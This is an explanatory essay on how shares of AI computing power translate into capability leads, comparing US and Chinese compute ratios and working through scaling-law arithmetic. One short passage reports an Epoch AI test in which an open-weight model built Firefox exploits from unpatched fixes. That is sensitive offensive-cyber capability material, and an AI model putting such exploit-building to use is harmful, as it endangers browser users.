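# Logarithmic returns to compute: how a share of computing power becomes a lead in AI capability

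## Compute, scaling and what counts as a lead

Artificial intelligence (AI) models improve as their developers spend more computing power, or *compute*, on them. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Yet most observers place the best Chinese models only months behind the best American ones. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that American labs lead by six to nine months and that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute.

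The same puzzle appears in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which gives America five times China's compute but still forecasts that China will be only three to six months behind. Its explanation is that many companies split each country's chips, while the lead depends on how much compute is concentrated in a single project. The returns to compute may also explain part of the puzzle. If a model's ability grows with the logarithm of its compute, seven times the compute gives far less than seven times the ability. It is less clear how much this reduces the political value of a majority share, because a small edge in ability can matter a great deal or not at all, depending on the contest.

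### Training, inference and the units of compute

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines compute in its broadest sense, as specialised chips together with the data centres and electricity that run them. More narrowly, the word can mean the hardware alone or the number of calculations a processor performs each second, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Researchers measure the total arithmetic in a single training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication.

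Estimates of a country's position usually concern its stock of chips, whereas the compute behind a model is measured in FLOP. The number of FLOP depends on how many chips somebody decides to gather and how long they run them. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second completes about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days at full capacity, and a hundred thousand such chips complete about 8.6 × 10^26.

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, that turns text into predictions. During *training*, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. *Inference* means running the trained model, which uses compute for every answer but does not change the weights. Training compute is used once per model, while inference compute grows with the number of users and the length of the answers.

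More compute can raise a model's ability both in training and in use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from extra compute at the time of use, which lets a model work through intermediate steps before it answers, and from *post-training*, the further training after the first long pass over text. Before that, most of the improvement came from larger models, more data and more compute in the initial training.

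Developers divide their compute among several uses, though. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* lists three, which are serving customers, research into stronger models, and safety research. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank IAPS, further divides the research into experiments, generating synthetic training data, and several rounds of training. Epoch AI also estimates separately who owns AI chips and who uses them, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents its estimates of use. An actor with seven times its rival's chips may therefore train its best model with much more or much less than seven times the FLOP.

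### What a logarithm does, and Altman's rule

The logarithm of a number is how many times 1 must be multiplied by a fixed base to reach that number. In base 10, the logarithms of 10, 100 and 1,000 are 1, 2 and 3. In base 2, it is the number of doublings, so the logarithm of 8 is 3. Equal ratios add equal amounts to the logarithm, so going from 1 to 2 adds as much as going from one million to two million.

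Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his February 2025 blog post *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence is approximately the logarithm of what its developer puts into training and running it. He said these resources are mainly training compute, data and inference compute, and that the gains are continuous and predictable.

Written as a formula, with *I* for intelligence and *R* for resources, the rule is

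*I* = *a* + *k* · log₂(*R*),

where *a* and *k* are constants. Each doubling of resources adds *k* points, whatever the starting level. The price of those points keeps rising. A developer that starts with one unit of resources pays one further unit for the first doubling and 512 further units for the tenth, and gets *k* points each time.

When two actors are compared, the constant *a* cancels, and the leader's advantage is *k* times the logarithm of the ratio of their resources. A leader with twice the follower's resources is *k* points ahead, one with four times as much is 2*k* points ahead, and one with eight times as much is 3*k* points ahead. Only the ratio matters, so the gap in points stays the same if both sides' resources grow a hundredfold. Wang's figure of seven to one for the United States and China is about 2.8 doublings.

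This is a statement about the shape of the curve and leaves its importance open. Altman gave no value for *k* and no unit of intelligence. If one step of *k* points separates a model that can run a cyberattack from one that cannot, a single doubling matters enormously. The shape itself also depends on the choice of scale. Suppose that every step of *k* points doubles the length of the tasks a model can finish. Measured in points, the returns to compute are logarithmic, and measured in task length they are proportional, since twice the resources then give twice the length. Anyone who says that returns are logarithmic has to say on which scale. (Altman's third observation, about the economic value of each step, pulls in the opposite direction from the first.)

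Altman also has a stake in the matter, since OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, according to figures that IAPS takes from the news site The Information. Still, the correlation between training compute and performance that underlies his remark has held for over a decade and across several orders of magnitude. IAPS adds that no one knows whether it will continue.

### Loss and effective compute

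Researchers have most carefully measured *loss*, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual one. A model that always gives the true continuation a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 (in natural logarithms), and one that always gives it a quarter has a loss of 1.39. Lower loss is better, but no model gets to zero because text is never wholly predictable. Many fitted formulas therefore include a floor, and the loss above that floor is the *reducible loss*.

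A *scaling law* is a formula that gives loss as a function of compute, model size or data. The textbook account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a power law, in which loss is proportional to a negative power of the resource. Weng's *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026) explains that a power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. A scaling law lets a developer estimate how good a model will be before paying for the full training run.

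Altman's rule differs from a power law, although people often quote the two as if they were the same. Under a power law, each doubling of compute cuts the loss by the same percentage, so the absolute improvement shrinks as the loss falls, whereas Altman's rule would keep it constant. The scaling laws that Altman appeals to also predict loss, and a loss curve alone does not justify conclusions about intelligence.

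Raw FLOP counts also don't account for the quality of training methods. Researchers express the improvement from a better method as a *compute-equivalent gain*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines this gain as *f*(*C*) if the old method needs compute *C* to reach some performance and the new method needs *C*/*f*(*C*). *Effective compute* is raw training compute multiplied by such gains from better algorithms and data. A follower with half the leader's chips has the same effective compute if its methods are twice as compute-efficient.

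The usual example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, which matched OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 at roughly one-tenth of the training cost, thanks to more efficient algorithms and better chips. IAPS reasonably objects that this does not make compute less important, because a developer with more chips can use the same methods to train a larger model. Better methods therefore close a gap only until the leader adopts them. They may even widen it, since *f* can depend on scale, and a method whose gain rises with *C* gives a larger benefit to the developer with more compute.

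### Three meanings of a lead

A *capability lead* can mean that the leader's best model scores higher, that the leader reached a given level earlier, or that the leader's model can do something no follower's model can.

Scores are the easiest measure of a lead to obtain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI builds from many tests. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Whether a gap of a few points is real depends partly on measurement error. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The choice of test also matters, because on a test marked out of 100, a model can lead one that scores 95 by at most five points, however much more capable it is. Rogelberg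 (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found a shrinking gap between American and Chinese models in Arena scores, which come from people voting between pairs of answers. That finding may not apply to other scales.

A lead in time is the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. Political discussion mostly uses this measure, and published figures for China's lag range from four months in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* to "up to nine" in Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). The number of months depends on how fast the whole field is advancing as well as on the gap between the two models. A ten-point gap is a one-year lead if the follower gains ten points a year, but a six-month lead if it gains twenty.

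A lead can also consist of an ability that only the leader has. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) uses Anthropic's model Mythos to illustrate what is at stake between the United States and China, because it can find security flaws that had previously gone undetected. Such an ability can quickly stop being exclusive. In an offline test by Epoch AI, GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. The researchers could not reproduce the result with Chrome. Still, attacks like these had previously taken considerable time and expertise, or special access to the most advanced models.

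The three kinds of lead can occur separately. A model can be a year ahead on every test without having any ability that changes what its owner can do to others, while a model only two months ahead may have such an ability.

### When a lead matters politically

Here, a lead is politically meaningful when it lets one actor impose outcomes that others cannot resist or match in time. Resisting means blocking the outcome by any means, including courts, armies and strikes, none of which needs AI, while matching means acquiring the same ability. "In time" means before the outcome becomes hard to reverse, so the length of a lead matters only relative to how long the action takes. Seven months is plenty of time to exploit a software flaw but very little to re-equip an army. Higher revenue or a better product is not in itself a political lead, though either may help to produce one.

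Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, makes the boldest claim for compute in competition between states. At a hearing on competition with China that AEI described, he argued that whoever fields the best models on the best infrastructure will likely win the 21st century, and that compute is the single most important input. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, argues more modestly that a longer American lead would allow more time to manage AI's risks and give the United States more leverage in negotiations. Leverage fits the working definition if the other side gives up something it would otherwise have kept. JPMorganChase doubts that the race for compute and better models is still the right frame, and describes a wider contest that tests each country's governance and economy. On that view, a state could lead in models and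 still fail to benefit from its lead.

The comparison changes between a government and its citizens, because the citizens are usually not building a rival model. Altman warned in *Three Observations* of authoritarian governments that use AI to control their populations through mass surveillance. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, described a scenario for 2028 in which authoritarian regimes shape the rules for AI and the best models make automated repression possible at scale. But a government that wants to read its citizens' messages may not need the best model. It needs one good enough for the task and enough inference compute to run it on everybody, so it could have an overwhelming lead over its citizens while trailing other states by a year.

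A company can also be ahead of a state. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 systems, found that companies had rapidly expanded their share of total performance while the shares of governments and universities shrank, so the first to have a dangerous capability may well be a company. Unlike a rival company, a government can respond by passing laws, demanding access, or seizing a data centre on its own territory. A foreign government without jurisdiction over the company has far fewer of these options.

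### From a share of chips to an imposed outcome

A majority of the world's compute has to go through several conversions to produce an outcome of this kind, and the advantage can shrink or grow at each one.

1. A country's or company's share of compute becomes the compute behind one model, after owners and uses have divided it.
2. That compute, with the quality of the methods, determines the model's loss.
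3. Lower loss shows up as higher scores on tests and capability indices.
4. Higher scores go with new abilities, some of which may appear suddenly, and with success at longer tasks.
5. The distance between two models becomes a number of months, which depends on how fast the follower moves and how much it can copy.
6. Abilities and months decide, or fail to decide, an actual contest. Here the leader can also spend its compute on running more copies of a model, letting it think for longer, or speeding up research.

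A share does not by itself fix the ratio that enters this chain. An actor with 51% of the world's compute has barely more than everyone else combined, yet it has ten times as much as a rival with 5%. The *compute ratio*, the leader's compute divided by the follower's, always needs two named parties. Three values serve as a worked example:

| Compute ratio | Leader's share of the two parties' total | Doublings between them |
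|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 1.0 |
| 3.5 to 1 | 78% | 1.8 |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 3.3 |

A two-to-one ratio in computing power represents a close contest, and ten to one represents a lopsided one. The ratio between the United States and China is about seven using the shares in *The Epoch Brief* and five using the older shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, so it falls between 3.5 and 10 when whole countries are compared. The ratio between each country's best single model may be quite different.

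## From a national share of chips to the compute behind one model

The compute ratio that a given share produces depends on how the remaining compute is divided among rivals. Suppose a country holds 60% of the world's compute. If a single rival holds the other 40%, the compute ratio is 1.5, or 0.6 doublings. If eight rivals hold 5% each, the country has 12 times the compute of each rival, or 3.6 doublings.

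For a leader with share *s* and *n* equal rivals, the ratio over each rival is

*r* = *n* · *s* / (1 − *s*).

Splitting every rival in two gives the leader one more doubling over each of them, even though the leader has no more chips than before. If the eight rivals instead pool their chips in one project, the ratio drops from 12 to 1.5 and the leader loses three doublings.

A majority of the world's compute guarantees only that an actor has more compute than any rival. An actor can also be far ahead without a majority, since one with 20% of the world's compute has twenty times as much as a rival with 1%.

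### What the national estimates count

Estimates of the ratio of US to Chinese computing power range from 5 to more than 14, mostly because they count different things. Many use the *H100-equivalent* (H100e), which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines as a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100e.

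AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. Its ratio of 5 to 1 between the United States and China comes from these shares, which it expected to stay about the same through 2027.

Other estimates are based on where the chips are. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI bases the 72% and 10% quoted earlier on customs records and domestic production data. Those figures cover the chips that have ended up in each country since 2022, including those China made itself.

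Counting by owner gives a larger ratio. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and all Chinese companies together at just over 5%, a ratio of roughly 14 to 1. But the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it covers only hardware from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei.

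ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, estimates all the compute China can use. It counts about 460,000 H100e of foreign chips bought legally, 452,000 smuggled, 904,000 made in China and 1,026,000 rented in data centres abroad. The total is 2.8 million, compared with the 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. If everyone else's chips counted as American, the ratio of US to Chinese compute would be about 6 to 1, so the true ratio on this count is somewhat lower.

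ChinaTalk's 90% range for the total is wide, from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, which by the same arithmetic gives a ratio anywhere from 10 to 1 down to 3 to 1. A colleague independently estimated the total from the compute that China's models need for training and use, and also got roughly 2.8 million. Smuggling is especially hard to estimate. Epoch AI's median for it is higher, at 660,000 H100e, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

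More recent national figures lie between these. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a post for the research group Forethought, uses 9 to 1. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives 8 to 1 for national use in its late-2026 report *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gave 10 to 1 for the total operations each side can perform.

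The gap in compute added each year is wider than the gap in the total stock. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much compute in 2026 as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress comparison that shows a larger gap, with American production of 6.89 million chips in the class of Nvidia's B300 against the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, a ratio of at least 43.

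| Estimate | What it counts | US to China |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Advanced chips in each country, 2024 | 5 |
| ChinaTalk | Chips China can use, including smuggled and rented ones, against all others | at most 6 |
| Epoch AI | Chips that reached each country since 2022 | 7 |
| Institute for Progress | National use, late 2026 | 8 |
| Parrack | National compute, October 2026 | 9 |
| Epoch AI | Chips that companies own, end of 2025 | 14 |
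| Somala and Bye | Output of Nvidia against Huawei, 2026 | 25 |

Huawei's output is only part of China's additions, because Chinese companies also buy chips from other domestic designers and from abroad. AI Futures Project based its estimate on spending instead. Chinese companies were spending about four times less than American ones on AI chips in 2025, and export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, made their compute around 60% more expensive. Multiplying 4 by 1.6 gives 6.4 times less new compute for China, which would leave the gap about the same.

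The difference matters because the stock grows quickly. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old by the end of the year. Suppose America starts with seven units and China with one, and the total triples within a year. If the additions split 25 to 1, the ratio of the stocks doubles to about 14, but if they split 6.4 to 1, the ratio hardly changes.

Policy can change the ratio just as fast. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how, in November 2026, Washington and the American labs moved against smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. If China lost all the rented capacity in ChinaTalk's estimate and other countries took it over, the 6 to 1 ratio would become about 10 to 1.

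The think tank CFR calculates that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. A count in H100e already includes that gap, so multiplying by it would count chip quality twice. H100e doesn't measure how much of the rated speed a developer gets in practice, which depends on memory, software and the connections between chips. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules, has only about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200, yet according to ChinaTalk it arguably serves users better than an H100. Software probably favours America, and Blablová and Rahman point out that China's top developers still rely primarily on Nvidia chips.

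For whole countries, 6 to 9 is a reasonable range for what each side can use today, and any single figure in it could be off by a factor of nearly two.

### From the country to the developer

No country trains a model with all its chips. The ratio between two developers is the national ratio multiplied by a correction for how concentrated each country's compute is:

developer ratio = national ratio × (leader's share of its country's compute ÷ follower's share of its country's compute).

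Parrack puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute at 9 to 1 between the countries and about 3.5 to 1 between a leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart. By the formula, the Chinese lab's share of China's compute must be about 2.6 times as large as the American lab's share of America's. The Institute for Progress puts the ratio at 8 to 1 between the countries and about 10 to 1 between the top five labs in each, which implies that the American top five have a somewhat larger share of their country's compute than the Chinese top five have of theirs.

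Unless the two reports define a lab's compute differently, which they may, the ratios of 3.5 and 10 can both be right only if one Chinese developer has far more compute than the others. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. A tenth of their 6.1 million total is about 610,000 H100e for five Chinese labs together, while a single Chinese lab with 3.5 times less compute than OpenAI would have about 500,000. ByteDance might be that lab, since its cluster in Johor, Malaysia, is the largest unknown in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips. Either way, the choice between 3.5 and 10, two of the three ratios in the worked example, depends heavily on which Chinese company counts as the follower.

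The leading American labs also each use a small share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI at 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the top five developers together at probably under half. The uncertainty comes partly from the delay between selling a chip and switching it on. Of the 20 million H100e sold, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, but 12 million if it takes six.

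Much of the rest is used to recommend videos, place advertisements or serve cloud customers. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, roughly five times as much as all Chinese companies combined. But about half of Google's compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with search, advertising and other products. OpenAI rents nearly all of its compute, yet it may have had more than DeepMind at the end of 2025, although the uncertainty intervals of the two estimates overlap too much to tell.

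### What a developer does with its chips

OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference, according to Epoch AI, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on reporting by The Information, which implies $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference in 2025, a split of about 60% to 40%.

Only part of the R&D compute goes into training the model that a developer releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the final run as the last step of a long and expensive search. Besides the experiments and synthetic data already mentioned, that search includes training models that are never released. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's total spending on cloud compute in 2024 with the estimated cost of the final runs for the models OpenAI released between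 spring 2024 and spring 2025, and found that most of the R&D compute had gone to other work.

If R&D uses about half of a lab's compute, and final training runs use less than half of that, then the final runs of all its models together use less than a quarter of the total. A follower can partly make up for having fewer chips by using a larger fraction of them for one run. Suppose the leader has ten units of compute and puts 10% into its best model, while the follower has one unit and puts in 30%. The ratio in chips is 10 to 1, but the ratio in training compute is only 3.3 to 1. The follower can then run fewer experiments and serve fewer users, which a comparison of the two models does not show. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that it is harder for export controls to affect an individual training run than an entire ecosystem.

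A lab's best model can use less training compute than its predecessor even as the lab's total computing power grows. OpenAI had raised training compute by about 100 times with each full generation of GPT, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in 2025, so anyone who inferred its stock of chips from GPT-5's training run would have wrongly thought the company was shrinking.

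### The largest sites

Data centres are big enough to see from space, so outsiders can estimate how many chips each side has gathered in one place. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia using commercial satellite images. They measured the cooling units on and around the buildings to estimate how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They excluded one of the campus's three zones because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. That left four buildings with a capacity of 286 megawatts. Blurred fan blades in the images, and in one case what looked like water vapour above a tower, suggested that three of the four were running.

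They inferred from Huawei's sales that the racks held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips. Together these provide an estimated 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. At equal efficiency, Horinger would need almost four years for a training run that Colossus 2 finishes in 100 days. Even if Horinger had 141,000 H100e, Colossus 2 would have about 8 times as much.

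Horinger is a reasonable example of China's largest sites, since Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will have 141,000 H100e in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

But the ratio between these sites doesn't show how much compute each developer has, because Huawei's campus probably serves many users and Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent part of Colossus 2. The comparison is more useful as evidence of how scattered China's compute is, since one of the country's largest sites holds about 3% of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate.

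### What pooling by a state would change

A government could try to gather those chips, or at least the right to use them, in a single project. AI Futures Project built its forecast on this possibility. It estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI had 5 to 10%, or 5 to 10 times as much. In the scenario, China has 15% of the world's compute and starts to concentrate it in 2026, bringing 10 of those 15 percentage points into one national project. The leading American company grows to 15 or 20% of the world's compute, while the rest of America's chips stay scattered.

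The leading American project then has only 1.5 to 2 times the compute of the leading Chinese one, at most one doubling, although America as a whole still has five times as much as China. AI Futures Project calls this a modest compute lead, and it is the 2-to-1 case of the worked example. AI Futures Project considers its assumptions generous to China, because they have China centralising quickly and almost completely while America hardly centralises at all.

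The newer estimates give a similar result. By ChinaTalk's figures, China has about 1.8 million H100e, excluding the chips it rents abroad, which its government could hardly commandeer. A single project using all of them would have about as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If the project used two-thirds of them, as in the scenario, OpenAI would have about 1.4 times as much compute.

Chinese officials would find it hard to get that much out of the chips. Companies are using them to serve customers, and the hardware is a mixture of Huawei's chips, smuggled Nvidia chips that Nvidia will not service, and H20s, which are better suited to inference than training. Many of the chips are also spread across different sites, and joining distant sites into one training run is harder than using a single large site. Slow connections seem unlikely to keep Chinese developers from using overseas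 chips for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk argues that they do. A developer can run the whole job inside one foreign data centre and send back only the finished weights.

America could pool its compute as well. The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates would together have about 3.4 times as much compute as there is inside China. If both governments pooled all the compute in their countries, the ratio between the two projects would return to the national ratio of between 6 and 9, so pooling helps China most when America does not respond.

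Some of this concentration may happen in America without a government order. Epoch AI gives a deliberately simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total each year. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Each American company would then have about 40% of the world's compute, four times as much as a Chinese project with 10%.

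A government could isolate researchers on a secure military base and ban their phones to keep a national project's methods from leaking, but AI Futures Project expects that many would quit. Still, a government can reassign existing chips much faster than it can build factories for new ones. In the scenario, China reassigns its chips in little more than a year, and the compute ratio between the leading projects falls to 2 or less while the national shares don't change.

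## From training compute to prediction loss

Suppose the leader's best model gets 2, 3.5 or 10 times the training compute of the follower's. A scaling law predicts how much lower its loss will be. The usual form is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−*α*).

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *L* is the loss and *E* is its floor. The remaining term, *A* · *C*^(−*α*), is the reducible loss. The constant *A* scales it, and the exponent *α* determines how quickly it falls as compute grows.

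When two models use the same methods and the leader has *r* times the follower's compute, the leader's reducible loss is *r*^(−*α*) times the follower's, whatever the values of *A* and *C*. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, calls this a ratio law because it relates changes in loss to changes in compute but does not specify the level of ability at any given budget.

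Lu derives the formula from a longer one that treats the model and its training text separately:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *P* · *N*^(−*p*) + *Q* · *D*^(−*q*).

*N* is the number of weights, and *D* is the number of *tokens*, the words and pieces of words in the training text. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so *C* ≈ 6*ND*, and a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. If the developer always picks the split with the lowest loss, the longer formula reduces to the shorter one, with *α* = *pq*/(*p* + *q*). *α* is smaller than either *p* or *q* because the compute has to be divided between enlarging the model and adding text.

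### Two fits of the same law

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) reports their exponent for compute as 0.057. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the longer formula and found *p* = 0.34 and *q* = 0.28, which gives an *α* of about 0.154.

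The two groups also gave different advice on how to use more compute. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule is to make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann's rule, often called *Chinchilla scaling* after the model his group trained, is to increase both by a factor of about 3.2.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises later work that explained why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed. Kaplan's models were small, his count of model weights left out those that turn tokens into numbers, and he used the same length of warm-up (an opening phase of training with smaller adjustments) for every model. Developers who followed his advice would have wasted compute, and they would have wasted more as their compute budgets grew. By 2023, switching to Hoffmann's rule gave about the same improvement as using 3.7 times the compute.

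The exponent *α* varies even among studies that use Hoffmann's approach. Porian and colleagues got values from 0.092 to 0.106 in 2024, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports 0.093. These studies used different text from Hoffmann's and split it into tokens differently, so *α* depends partly on the data.

### The three compute ratios

Gundlach and colleagues use Hoffmann's results in the rounded form

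*L* = 1.7 + 1070 · *C*^(−0.155).

For a follower that trains its model with 10^25 FLOP, the formula gives a reducible loss of 0.143 and a total loss of 1.843. The leader's results are:

| Compute ratio | Leader's loss | Gap to the follower | Cut in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1.828 | 0.015 | 10% |
| 3.5 to 1 | 1.818 | 0.025 | 18% |
| 10 to 1 | 1.800 | 0.043 | 30% |

Even the leader with ten times the compute has a total loss only 2.3% lower, but most of that total is the floor, which neither side can remove.

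A loss gap of 0.043 means that the leader's model gives the correct next token a probability about 4% higher, on a geometric average. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much ordinary text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. By their formula, the observer needs about 180 tokens for a 2-to-1 compute gap, 105 for a 3.5-to-1 gap and 62 for a 10-to-1 gap. An ideal observer could therefore detect a doubling of compute within a page of text, although a casual reader would probably not notice it.

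Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/*α*) times the compute, which is 88 times with an exponent of 0.155. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of roughly 90. Halving the reducible loss again takes another factor of 88, or about 7,700 times the original compute. None of the ratios of national compute between the United States and China comes close to 88.

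The answer depends heavily on the exponent:

| Exponent *α* | Cut at 2 to 1 | Cut at 3.5 to 1 | Cut at 10 to 1 | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.057 (Kaplan) | 4% | 7% | 12% | 190,000 times |
| 0.093 (small models, *On the Origin*) | 6% | 11% | 19% | 1,700 times |
| 0.155 (Hoffmann, rounded) | 10% | 18% | 30% | 88 times |

Kaplan's value is the least credible because later researchers found specific errors behind it. The other values imply that a leader with ten times the compute would reduce prediction loss by between a fifth and a third.

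The floor is uncertain too. Hoffmann's group estimated it at 1.69, but Besiroglu and colleagues got 1.8 when they refitted the same data. The difference of 0.11 is nearly as large as the follower's reducible loss in the example. One can't just subtract 0.11 from that loss, because a different floor also changes the fitted *A* and *α*. Still, the percentages in both tables are less certain than they look.

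### A power law or a logarithm

Under the formula with *α* = 0.155, each doubling of compute removes about 10% of the remaining reducible loss. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, the first doubling lowers the loss by 0.0145 and the tenth lowers it by 0.0055. If loss followed a true logarithm, every doubling would lower it by 0.0145. Loss would reach its floor at about 900 times the starting compute and then fall below it, which is impossible. Loss can therefore follow a logarithm only over a limited range of compute.

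Within such a range, the two curves can be almost identical. When *α* · ln *r* is well below 1,

*r*^(−*α*) ≈ 1 − *α* · ln *r*,

and the right-hand side is a logarithm. For a ratio of 2, this approximation gives a cut of 10.7% instead of the exact 10.2%. For a ratio of 3.5 it gives 19.4% instead of 17.6%, and for a ratio of 10 it gives 35.7% instead of 30.0%. At a ratio of 1,000 it fails completely, giving a cut of 107% where the power law gives 66%. A smaller exponent extends the range. With Kaplan's 0.057, the two curves differ by less than one percentage point even at 10 to 1, and ordinary noise in the measurements could easily hide that.

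"Logarithmic" is thus a fair description of the gap between two rivals at one moment, if neither has much more than ten times the other's compute. It is the wrong word for the path of a single model family over many years, because the steps in loss keep shrinking. (The gap between two rivals who both keep growing shrinks as well.)

There is also a scale on which the logarithm is exact. Taking logarithms of the reducible loss gives

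log₂(*L* − *E*) = log₂ *A* − *α* · log₂ *C*,

so every doubling of compute brings the same *α* halvings of the reducible loss, however much compute the developer already has. On this scale the leader is ahead by 0.16 halvings at 2 to 1, 0.28 at 3.5 to 1 and 0.51 at 10 to 1. Altman's rule and the scaling law then agree, and his constant *k* is simply *α*. Fogelson and colleagues make a good case for this scale, since scores on tests seem to track the logarithm of the loss more closely than the loss.

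### When the text runs out

The formula assumes that a developer can always find more text of the same quality. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says a shortage of data could plausibly slow progress before 2030.

Hoffmann's longer formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of a text shortage. With 10^25 FLOP, the best split is a model of about 117 billion weights and 14 trillion tokens of text. The model's limited size accounts for 0.070 of the reducible loss and the limited text for 0.085. If neither side can get more text, a leader with ten times the compute can only make its model larger, which cuts the reducible loss by 25% instead of 30%. If the leader has twice the compute, the shortage shrinks the cut by less than one percentage point.

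A shortage of text would reduce the benefit of extra compute much more at higher compute ratios. A hundredfold lead would cut the reducible loss by 36% instead of 51%, and no amount of compute could cut it by more than 45%. The shortage would therefore matter little between two developers of the sizes considered here, but it would make the next few hundredfold increases in compute far less valuable to everyone.

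Better text can also substitute for compute. In one large comparison of datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, most of the older web collections were within a factor of three of each other in compute efficiency. The researchers claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. If that gain held at larger scales, a follower with such a dataset could cancel out a 10-to-1 compute disadvantage, as long as it kept both the dataset and the recipe for it from the leader.

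### Methods that work better at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests whether a method's compute-equivalent gain depends on how much compute a developer has. Its experiments compare the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before 2017. The models were tiny, with 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and all were trained on the same collection of web text.

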